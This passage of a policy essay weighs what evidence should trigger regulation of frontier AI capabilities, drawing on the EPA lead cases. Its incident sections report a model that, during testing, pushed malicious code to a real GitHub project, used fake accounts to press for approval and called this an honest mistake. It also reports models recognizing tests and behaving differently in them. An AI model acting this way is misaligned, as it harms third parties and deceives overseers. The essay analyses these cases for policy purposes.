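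A trend forecast is the only evidence available about a model that does not exist yet. Anthropic's warning in early 2025 was such a forecast, and its finding in September 2026 that a model had reached CB-1 suggests the warning was right about the direction of the trend. But one success by a company forecasting its own products is weak evidence that such forecasts are reliable. Capability forecasts also don't cover whether anyone will want to misuse the model or whether the safeguards will work.

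#### Incidents during testing

An incident, even one that injures no one, is the most convincing evidence that a model can and will do something, because the model has already done it. In July 2026, AISI tested the hacking skills of seven models in a total of 122 runs on simulated networks. In 10 of those runs, models took unauthorized actions on the real internet, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026). Claude Mythos 5 did so in 9 of its 43 runs.

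In the worst case, Mythos 5 treated a stranger's software project on the code-sharing site GitHub as part of the exercise. It submitted malicious code to the project and used fake accounts to press for approval. When a reviewer objected, it called the problem an honest mistake and tried to add the code again. The project's developer never approved the code, and AISI found no real harm.

Nine runs in 43 is about 21 percent. AISI had deliberately allowed internet access and switched off the safeguards that normally block cyberattacks, so the incident shows how the model behaved under those conditions, but the rate is weak evidence of how often customers would see the same behavior.

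Incident counts also depend on how thorough the search is. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026) describes an earlier search of about 141,000 test transcripts, which found three cases of Claude models breaking into real systems. That search had missed some transcripts, and a fourth case turned up in August. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as serious. The wider search is reassuring, but it may also have missed incidents, since the narrower one had seemed reassuring a month earlier.

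### What a negative test leaves

The value of a passed test can be calculated if one knows how often the test is wrong. Suppose that, before testing, a developer thinks there is a 20 percent chance that its model has a dangerous capability. The test detects the capability 70 percent of the time when it is there, and raises a false alarm 10 percent of the time when it is not. Among 1,000 models like this one, the results would be:

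| | Positive test | Negative test | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Has the capability | 140 | 60 | 200 |
| Lacks the capability | 80 | 720 | 800 |
| Total | 220 | 780 | 1,000 |

Of the 780 models that pass, 60 have the capability anyway, so a negative result leaves a probability of

60 ÷ 780 ≈ 8 percent.

After a positive result, the probability is 140 ÷ 220, or about 64 percent.

The negative result cut the developer's estimate by more than half, to 8 percent, but did not rule the capability out. Whether 8 percent is low enough depends on how much worse it is to miss the capability than to raise a false alarm. If it is 19 times as bad, precautions are worthwhile above 5 percent, so the developer should keep its safeguards even though the model passed the test. A regulator who had to show that the capability was more likely than not could act only on the positive result.

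A second negative test of the same quality would lower the probability to about 3 percent, but only if the two tests, like the lead studies, would not go wrong for the same reason.

Developers know least about the 70 percent figure. To measure it, they would need to run the test on models that definitely have the capability and count how many it catches. If the true figure is 35 percent, the test misses 130 of the 200 dangerous models, and a model that passes has a 130 ÷ 850, or about 15 percent, chance of being dangerous. A developer could not tell from a passed test whether the true figure was 70 or 35 percent.

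### Models that suspect a test

That figure could fall if models recognize tests and behave differently in them. This is mainly a problem for tests of how a model chooses to behave, such as whether it will deceive people or exceed its permissions. It would affect a test of biological knowledge only if a model deliberately did badly.

AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2, 2026) reported that a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered in 96 percent of cases that it might be in a test of its alignment, meaning whether it behaves as its developer intends. The testers therefore had almost no cases in which the model clearly took the situation to be real. That alone doesn't show that the results were wrong, because a model can notice a test and still behave as it would anywhere else.

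Anthropic's figures come closer to measuring the effect on behavior. The company examined the internal workings of its models during automated audits and had another model judge whether awareness of a test had shaped a real choice. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that the judging model found this in 43 percent of transcripts for Mythos 5.2, compared with 32 to 36 percent for three earlier models. The post criticizes Anthropic for giving little or no estimate of whether the awareness made the model behave better or worse, or by how much. That criticism is fair, because nobody can correct the test results without such an estimate.

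A model that believes it is being tested may become more cautious or more aggressive. Newer models showed far less of the behavior seen in the GitHub incident, and Anthropic suggested that better training may have contributed, but AISI could not rule out that the models were cautious because they recognized the test. Mythos 5 seems to have become more aggressive when it believed it was in a test, and in the original incident that belief was wrong. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, reran the situation in simulation and found that the model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that the people it was attacking were simulated. It also often attacked in situations where, when asked, it said that this would harm real people. The researchers recommend treating bad behavior as important evidence even when a model's reasoning mentions a simulation.

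METR had already cited models' awareness of being tested as a reason for doubt in its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025). In another METR review, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) examined Anthropic's claim that the risk of catastrophe from its models' misalignment was low. Their best guess was that the claim was correct, but mainly because the models were not yet capable enough to do such damage. They gave less credit to the company's safeguards and training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk if there were one.

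If the reviewers are right, the reassurance will not last long. It depends on what models cannot yet do, and Anthropic's tests of behavior would not necessarily show when that changes. The review was fairly light and relied only on Anthropic's internal report. Anthropic could have vetoed the review, but it made no redactions, and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions.

METR had much more access for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), but the public got less. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it could help competitors. Researchers at both organizations were unsure how to interpret much of the redacted evidence. In *Ethyl*, the companies could challenge every study EPA relied on because the studies were in a public file. Outsiders cannot challenge redacted evidence, whether they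 think Anthropic has been too relaxed or too alarmed.

### Whether the tests exaggerate

Critics of these precautions think that developers overestimate the danger more often than they underestimate it. They argue that models supply information anyone could find with a search engine, and that an attacker also needs materials, equipment and hands-on experience, which no chatbot provides. A model can do well on every written test and still not help an attacker in the laboratory.

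This is a strong objection to treating a benchmark score as a measure of danger. It is weaker against a novice trial with a proper control group, because the comparison subtracts what people could have found on their own. A model may also help with practical work by diagnosing failed experiments, so the gap between written and practical skill may shrink and should be measured.

Critics can also point to artificial test conditions. In some challenges in AISI's hacking test, the only intended solution mistakenly ran through a network that the instructions had put off limits. Mythos 5 attacked that network in 7 of 10 such runs. A person given an impossible assignment might cut corners too, and it would be a mistake to treat 70 percent as the model's ordinary rate of disobedience. However, the faulty instructions don't excuse the fake accounts.

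Testers usually switch off the safeguards as well, which makes a model look more dangerous than the product customers use. They do so because anyone who steals the weights or finds a jailbreak will be using the model without its safeguards. Safeguards can also be off by accident. For 11 months, tens of thousands of Anthropic's contractors used its models with the biological classifiers off, so tests without classifiers matched the models they were using.

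## Which evidentiary trigger a statute should set for predicted AI capabilities

A company can restrict its own model on a suspicion, but a government that restricts someone else's model needs a trigger that a court can apply. The lead cases offer one, though how well it works for AI depends on how closely AI resembles lead.

### Where AI resembles lead

In both cases officials have to decide before the evidence is conclusive. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) calls this the "evidence dilemma". Acting early can entrench measures that don't work, while waiting for conclusive data can leave people open to serious harm. Waiting may be riskier with AI than it was with lead, because once a developer publishes a model's weights, nobody can recall the copies. EPA could tighten its gasoline limit later, although that did not remove the lead already in the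 soil.

Harm from AI would also have many causes. A biological attack takes materials, equipment and skill as well as advice, and the advice could come from several companies' models. Under *Ethyl*, EPA could regulate leaded gasoline if lead from its exhaust added significantly to a dangerous total exposure, even if that lead was not dangerous by itself. By the same reasoning, an agency could regulate a model that supplies one missing part of an attack, but not a model that adds very little.

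AI developers hold much of the evidence, probably a larger share than the lead companies did. Bengio and colleagues report that developers often keep their training data and safety problems to themselves, and that their internal systems are more capable than anything outsiders can use. EPA could help pay for a survey of blood lead, but an agency cannot easily repeat a training run that costs hundreds of millions of dollars.

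*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), which Governor Newsom requested around the time he vetoed SB 1047, describes how this can go wrong. ExxonMobil's researchers modeled future warming with 63 to 83 percent accuracy, while the company publicly treated such projections as speculative. The report does not accuse AI companies of the same motives, but it recommends that outsiders check the information they provide.

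### Where the comparison fails

EPA could calculate an air standard for lead because scientists knew roughly how lead in air raises lead in blood, and how lead in blood affects children. No comparable relationship links a model's computation or test scores to a number of casualties. According to Bengio and colleagues, computer scientists cannot yet give robust, quantifiable assurances that a system will avoid a particular harmful behavior. A statute that told an agency to set AI limits with "an adequate margin of safety" would require a calculation that nobody can do.

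There is also no history of exposure to a capability that does not exist yet. Bommasani and colleagues answer that evidence need not consist of past harm, since nobody has to watch a nuclear weapon explode to predict that it would do great damage. They are right in principle, but the example makes AI forecasting seem more reliable than it is. Physicists could calculate a bomb's effects from well-tested theory, whereas forecasts of the next model's abilities come from trends and judgment.

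AI changes much faster than gasoline did. More than five years passed between EPA's first notice about gasoline lead and the full court's ruling. Bengio and colleagues wrote in February 2026 that AI agents could reliably complete some programming tasks that take a person half an hour, up from under 10 minutes a year earlier, and models have since gone well beyond that. If an agency took five years to rule on one model, hardly anyone would still be using that model when the ruling came.

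Both kinds of mistake could also do far more harm than they did with lead. Refiners could replace lead's octane at moderate cost, but delaying a capable model may postpone medical research, or tools that let defenders find software flaws before attackers do. The worst outcomes people fear from AI, such as an engineered pandemic, would do far more harm than any one pollutant. The case for acting before anyone is hurt still holds, but these differences make it unwise to copy EPA's procedure or to use one threshold for every kind of restriction.

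### Demonstrated harm or added risk

The most demanding trigger would let government restrict a model only after AI had hurt people, or after someone had measured its "marginal risk", the danger it adds beyond that of existing technology. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) quotes several people who lean this way, including Martin Casado, a partner at the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, who wrote that lawmakers should depart from existing regulation only once they understand marginal risk.

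The best argument for such a trigger is that officials can imagine more catastrophes than they can prepare for. Princeton researchers Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor point out in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* that governments don't worry much about alien invasion. Early rules may also aim at the wrong problem and be hard to remove.

The researchers best known for calling for evidence-based AI policy ask for less evidence than Casado does. In a 2024 article that Casper and colleagues quote, Rishi Bommasani and sixteen coauthors reserved their "high evidentiary standard" for "highly committal policy". In the California report, Bommasani and colleagues count simulations, adversarial testing and historical comparisons as evidence alongside observed harm, but they recommend that policymakers focus on marginal risk, measured against older technologies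 such as search engines.

Casper and colleagues object that a clean record can mislead. The space shuttle Challenger flew nine successful missions before it exploded in 1986. Suppose, for illustration, that every launch carried a 7 percent chance of disaster. The chance of nine safe launches in a row would still have been

0.93^9 ≈ 52 percent,

so the record could not distinguish a safe shuttle from a very dangerous one. They add that researchers tend to study whatever is easy to measure, and that the companies facing regulation pay for much of the research. A legislature that waits for evidence may therefore put off the very rules that would produce it.

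Defenders can reply that measuring marginal risk does not require casualties, because a trial with a control group can measure it safely. That answers much of the objection, but the result depends on the baseline. Bengio and colleagues note that some companies compare a new model's risk with the risk from models already available. If each of ten successive models raises a beginner's chance of success by a tenth, none looks alarming beside its predecessor. Together they multiply that chance by

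1.1^10 ≈ 2.6.

EPA would have made the same mistake if it had judged each source of lead in isolation. A statute that relies on marginal risk should set a fixed baseline, such as what a beginner can do with a search engine and no AI model.

The two camps disagree less than the titles of their papers suggest. Casper and colleagues distinguish substantive rules, which limit what developers may do with their systems, from process rules, which govern how developers go about their work and mostly require documents. They accept that limited understanding can be a legitimate reason to postpone a substantive rule, but argue that it is a reason to adopt process rules sooner. The camps still disagree about how much evidence is needed for a measure that falls between the two kinds of rule, such as a short delay.

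### A reasoned finding of significant risk

Under a trigger like the one in *Ethyl*, an agency could restrict a model once it had found a significant risk and given a rational explanation for that finding based on a record. This trigger suits scattered evidence because the agency could combine a trial too small to be convincing by itself, a successful jailbreak, and a trend across several models. If the trigger is worded generally, it can also cover hazards that legislators didn't list.

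Such a trigger would fit existing American practice. *Constitutional Law and AI Governance* (2025) says that an agency that licensed AI models would have to support its criteria with evidence, apply them consistently and give a reasonable basis for failing a model. The D.C. Circuit checked much the same things in *Ethyl*.

The main objection comes from Narayanan and Kapoor, who regard estimates of existential risk from AI as speculation presented as numbers. In their book *AI Snake Oil*, which Casper and colleagues quote, they write that "we have no past data to calibrate our predictions." If they are right, an official could call almost any risk significant, or none. *Bounding the Black Box* (2026) raises the related problem that no major framework for regulating AI has defined acceptable risk in measurable terms.

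An agency can start by asking whether a model makes beginners much better at a particular dangerous task, which researchers can test, rather than by estimating the probability of human extinction. In *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, Lohn (2026) grants that expert guesses may be the best evidence available but points out that policymakers can ask experts for more than a probability. The lack of data also weakens confident claims that the risk is negligible.

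This reply leaves a gap between capability and harm. Under any trigger, the agency must still judge how many people would try to misuse the model and what else would stop them. With a written finding, critics can at least see where the agency used judgment and attack it. The more serious weakness is that notice and comment can take longer than a model stays current.

### Fixed proxies such as computation or test scores

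If a legislature sets a numerical threshold in advance, officials don't have to prove that a model is dangerous, and developers know early whether the law applies to them. Casper and colleagues think that computation and cost may be the only workable proxies until agencies can evaluate models well.

*If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (Karnofsky 2024) describes a trigger that depends on tests. If a model has a specified dangerous capability, its developer must have specified safeguards in place, and must delay the model until they are ready. Karnofsky's main example is the ability to give advice that would give a malicious person a substantial chance, perhaps above 10 percent, of making and releasing a catastrophic weapon. Nobody can test that directly, so testers use easier tasks. To leave a buffer, Karnofsky suggests requiring the safeguards when tests show that the capability is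 near.

People who disagree about when AI will become dangerous can still agree on such a rule, because if the capability never arrives, the rule requires little beyond testing. Karnofsky discloses that he is married to Anthropic's president and has a financial interest in both Anthropic and OpenAI through her. Both companies had already partly adopted the framework he proposes, but the argument for it does not depend on trusting him.

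LawAI's *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group on AI Frontier* (2025), a comment on a draft of the California report, warns that numerical thresholds are particularly likely to become obsolete. Legislators can schedule updates, but they do not always meet their own schedules.

Thresholds based on behavior can also fail because people may stop finding the behavior alarming once models show it. *Retroactive If-Then Commitments* lists conditions that someone in 2020 might have set for pausing AI development, such as a model acting deceptively or pretending to share its developers' aims. Models have since done these things or come close, and the post argues that companies should therefore pause.

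Unlike an unwritten intention, a statute would bind developers. But some of the signs taken to indicate dangerous capabilities may have been poor ones, since a model can deceive researchers in an exercise without being able to do serious damage outside it. Karnofsky expected that many of the tests in use in 2024 might look ill-conceived a year or two later. Reaching a fixed number is therefore a good reason to examine a model but a weak reason to ban it.

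### Proof of safety by the developer

The last trigger reverses the burden of proof. A model stays off the market until its developer shows that it is safe, so a lack of evidence counts against release. *Rescuing the Strong Precautionary Principle from Its Critics* (Sachs, 2011) argues that such a rule makes clear to firms that they must research the risks of their products. This argument applies especially well to AI because the developer already has the model, the test results and the staff who understand both.

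Policymakers have given this option little attention. *Regulating AI* (2026), a study of American state policy reports, found that the reports often treated AI as unavoidable and largely ignored the possibility of slowing or refusing it. The study mentions shifting the burden of proof as one alternative.

Sunstein's *Beyond the Precautionary Principle* (2003) rejects the strongest forms of precaution because they lead "in no direction at all". Every option creates some risk, including doing nothing. If a model could speed up drug discovery, withholding it might cause deaths, and nobody can prove the delay is safe. As for the model itself, Karnofsky thinks testers will probably never be able to rule out a dangerous capability completely. A trigger that treats a model as safe only once they have done so therefore amounts to a ban.

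The best reply is to ask developers to prove something narrower. Bengio and colleagues describe the safety case, a structured, evidence-backed argument that a system is acceptably safe in a particular context. A developer could use one to show that its safeguards withstand a specified kind of attack, without showing that the model lacks the dangerous ability. Sunstein's objection is also weaker if the reviewer may weigh the benefits of release. But somebody must decide what counts as acceptably safe, and the expense of proof would favor the largest companies.

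### Weighing a measure against its cost

A report costs much less than a ban, so it makes little sense to require the same evidence for both. Let *p* be the probability of a harm, *H* its size, *s* the share of it that a measure would prevent, and *C* the cost of the measure, including any benefits people give up. The measure is worthwhile when

*p* × *H* × *s* > *C*.

This agrees with the earlier inequality, *p* > *R* / (*R* + *H*), if restricting a harmless model causes a loss of *C* and failing to restrict a harmful one causes a net loss of *sH* − *C*.

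If a model has a 2 percent chance of contributing to a disaster that would do $500 billion in damage, the expected damage is $10 billion. These figures, like all those in the table, are invented.

| Measure | Share of harm prevented | Cost | Expected harm prevented | Worthwhile at 2%? | Worthwhile above |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reporting duty | 2% | $20 million | $200 million | Yes | 0.2% |
| Three-month delay | 30% | $2 billion | $3 billion | Yes | 1.3% |
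| Ban | 80% | $60 billion | $8 billion | No | 15% |

The last column is *C* ÷ (*s* × *H*). On these numbers a ban needs 75 times the probability that a reporting duty does. Even that understates the evidence needed for a ban, because it compares the ban with doing nothing. Compared with the delay, the ban prevents another 50 percent of the harm and costs another $58 billion, so it becomes the better choice only above

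58 ÷ (0.5 × 500) ≈ 23 percent.

At 20 percent, for example, the ban would pass the simple test, but the delay would do more good relative to the burden it imposes. An agency should therefore compare each measure with the next milder one.

The table also leaves out much of the value of a report, which is that officials learn something. Suppose the 2 percent comes from a 5 percent chance that the model really has the dangerous capability, in which case disaster is 40 percent likely. Without further information, the delay is the best choice and gains $1 billion after its cost. If a report could reveal the truth in time, officials would ban the model in the bad case, for a net gain of $100 billion, and leave it alone otherwise. The average gain would be

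0.05 × 100 = $5 billion.

The information is therefore worth $4 billion. Even if reports settled the question only one time in 20, that alone would make them worth $200 million, ten times their cost. This supports Casper and colleagues' view that ignorance is a reason to require documents, but only if someone competent reads them and has the power to act.

#### Disputed probabilities and unlimited harms

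One expert may estimate *p* at 0.1 percent and another at 10 percent. The rule cannot be used to decide who is right, and the average of their estimates has no special authority. But the rule can be used to find where their disagreement matters. Neither estimate justifies the ban in the table, and even the skeptic has a reason to consider reports because of the value of information, so the two need to argue mainly about the delay. Narayanan and Kapoor similarly favor policies that help across a wide range of risk estimates.

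The rule breaks down when *H* has no practical limit. If a life is worth $10 million, another invented figure, the deaths of eight billion people would be a loss of $80 quadrillion. The ban would then be worthwhile at any probability above

60 billion ÷ (0.8 × 80 quadrillion) ≈ 1 in a million.

Nobody can tell a one-in-a-million chance from a one-in-a-billion chance for an event that has never happened, so almost any story about extinction would justify the ban. An opponent could answer with a story in which the ban causes extinction, perhaps by leaving the lead to a more reckless country, and the rule would then forbid the ban. Sunstein described this paralysis. The *Ethyl* court avoided it by leaving room to disregard extremely improbable disasters. A statute should do the same by requiring some evidence that connects the particular capability to the harm before the size of the harm counts.

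### One model under the four triggers

A hypothetical developer has trained a model with 4 × 10^25 operations. It asks beginners to attempt a harmless laboratory task that resembles a hard step in making a biological weapon. 12 of 40 succeed with the new model, 10 of 40 with the developer's previous model, and 5 of 40 with only a search engine. Nobody has been hurt, but outside testers get past the new model's safeguards in 30 hours.

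A trigger that requires demonstrated harm would not apply to the model. A marginal risk trigger might not either, because the difference between 12 and 5 is not statistically significant at the 5 percent level in groups this small. If the law measured marginal risk against the previous model, the difference would be only two people.

An agency applying the *Ethyl* test could find a significant risk because successes more than doubled, the increase is consistent with the earlier model's result, and the safeguards failed. The agency could also rationally decide to wait, since the trial was small and used a substitute task.

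The model exceeds the EU's computation threshold of 10^25 operations but falls below the 10^26 threshold in the American state laws. A threshold based on test scores, set at twice the success rate of people with a search engine, would require safeguards immediately.

If the developer had to prove safety, it could not release the model yet. The developer might never release the model if the law required proof that the model gives no dangerous help. If the law instead required safeguards that withstand expert attack for a set time, the developer would know what to fix.

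In this case, the developer should strengthen the safeguards and repeat the trial with about 80 people in each group, enough to detect a true difference of this size about four times in five. That might take a few months. Neither a threshold based only on computation nor a trigger that requires demonstrated harm would let an official require these steps, and a full finding of significant risk might come too late.

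### Choices for the drafter

#### May act or must act

Section 108 of the Clean Air Act used the word "shall", which forced EPA to list lead but also gave it a reason not to admit that lead was harmful. Section 211 used "may", so the decision depended on who ran the agency. A statute on AI could make mild steps mandatory and severe ones discretionary. It should also set a deadline for the agency to decide, because inaction is hard to challenge when the agency never formally refuses to act. The agency should be allowed to refuse only for reasons based on the evidence or the effects of the measure.

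#### A minimum risk

A statute needs some minimum threshold to exclude remote dangers, but if an agency had to show that a disaster was more likely than not, it could never have acted on the 2 percent probability in the example. That burden, which three justices proposed for benzene, makes more sense for facts that testers can check, such as whether a model helps beginners more than a search engine does. The agency could then judge from those facts whether the risk is significant. It should also have to state the period and number of people it is considering, and every step it assumes between the capability and the harm.

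#### Admissible evidence

The statute should expressly allow an agency to rely on controlled trials, red-teaming, incidents, trends across models and informed forecasts. Otherwise a court may read "evidence" as narrowly as Judge Wilkey read "facts". The statute should also require a developer that relies on a negative result to show that its test would probably have found the capability.

Some of this evidence will be too dangerous or commercially sensitive to publish. The agency could give the court the full record and let outside experts with security clearance examine the evidence. This would be a weaker check than the public file in *Ethyl*, but better than redacting the evidence for everyone.

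#### Remedies graded to the evidence

*Ethyl* does not make the remedy depend on the strength of the evidence, so the statute has to. EU law already contains a general principle of this kind. As *The science and practice of proportionality in AI risk evaluations* (2026) explains, a regulator's measure must be suitable and necessary, and its burden must not clearly outweigh its benefit. An American statute could write the steps down:

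| What the agency has | What it could require | For how long |
|---|---|---|
| A model above a computation or general ability threshold | Registration, testing, incident reports | While the model is in use |
| Test results near a capability threshold, or safeguards that testers have broken | More tests, stronger safeguards, a delay | Up to 90 days |
| A reasoned finding of significant risk | Limits on access or use | One year, renewable |
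| The same finding, with reasons why milder measures would fail | A ban or recall | One year, renewable |

Under this scheme, fixed numerical thresholds trigger the examination, a finding like the one in *Ethyl* justifies restrictions, and the developer has to show that its safeguards work. Nobody has to demonstrate harm first. The scheme is weakest in the second row, where an official could delay a product for three months on thin evidence. The agency should have to publish its reasons immediately, take comments during the delay, and not order a second delay on the same evidence.

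#### Duties to produce evidence

Casper and colleagues list 15 goals that do not require anyone to show danger first, including registration, independent risk assessments, records of computation, shutdown procedures and protection for whistleblowers. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), which summarizes points of agreement among AI researchers, also supports reporting by frontier developers as a way to generate evidence.

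Companies have a reason not to test their models for dangerous capabilities. Casper and colleagues quote legal advice that warns firms against writing down possible dangers, since an opposing lawyer may later use the document. A statute can change that incentive by penalizing a failure to test more heavily than a bad test result. It could also let the agency assume that a model has a capability its developer did not test for, but only to justify a temporary measure.

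#### Replacement risks

Before restricting a model, the agency should ask what its users will switch to. They might choose a model with published weights and no working safeguards, or one from a country the law does not reach. MTBE showed that a single forecast is not enough. McGarity counts five points at which EPA or Congress could have prevented that crisis or greatly reduced it. The agency should therefore ask again each time it renews a restriction.

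#### Expiry and review

Restrictions should expire unless the agency renews them with current evidence, because both the models and the defenses against them will have changed. An agency could then end a justified restriction by doing nothing, so the statute could require a public decision, with reasons, before the expiry date. Thresholds also need a yearly review, including whether computation or a particular test is still the right thing to measure.

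When EPA repealed the greenhouse gas finding, it interpreted section 202 as requiring the agency to issue a finding and its standards together. An AI statute should therefore state that the agency may publish a finding first and choose the remedy later. An early finding would give developers time to prepare and keep the expense of a particular remedy from influencing the judgment about danger.

#### Who decides

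Legislators should decide which kinds of harm the law covers, what remedies exist and roughly how much risk is too much. They should also state explicitly that the law extends to new kinds of danger, because courts are now least willing to infer decisions like these from general wording. Developers should supply the evidence but not have the final say. Bengio and colleagues found no established way to validate, before release, a developer's decision that a risk is acceptable. To validate such decisions, an agency would need its own engineers and biologists, access to the models, and enough money to run a larger trial when a developer's is too small.
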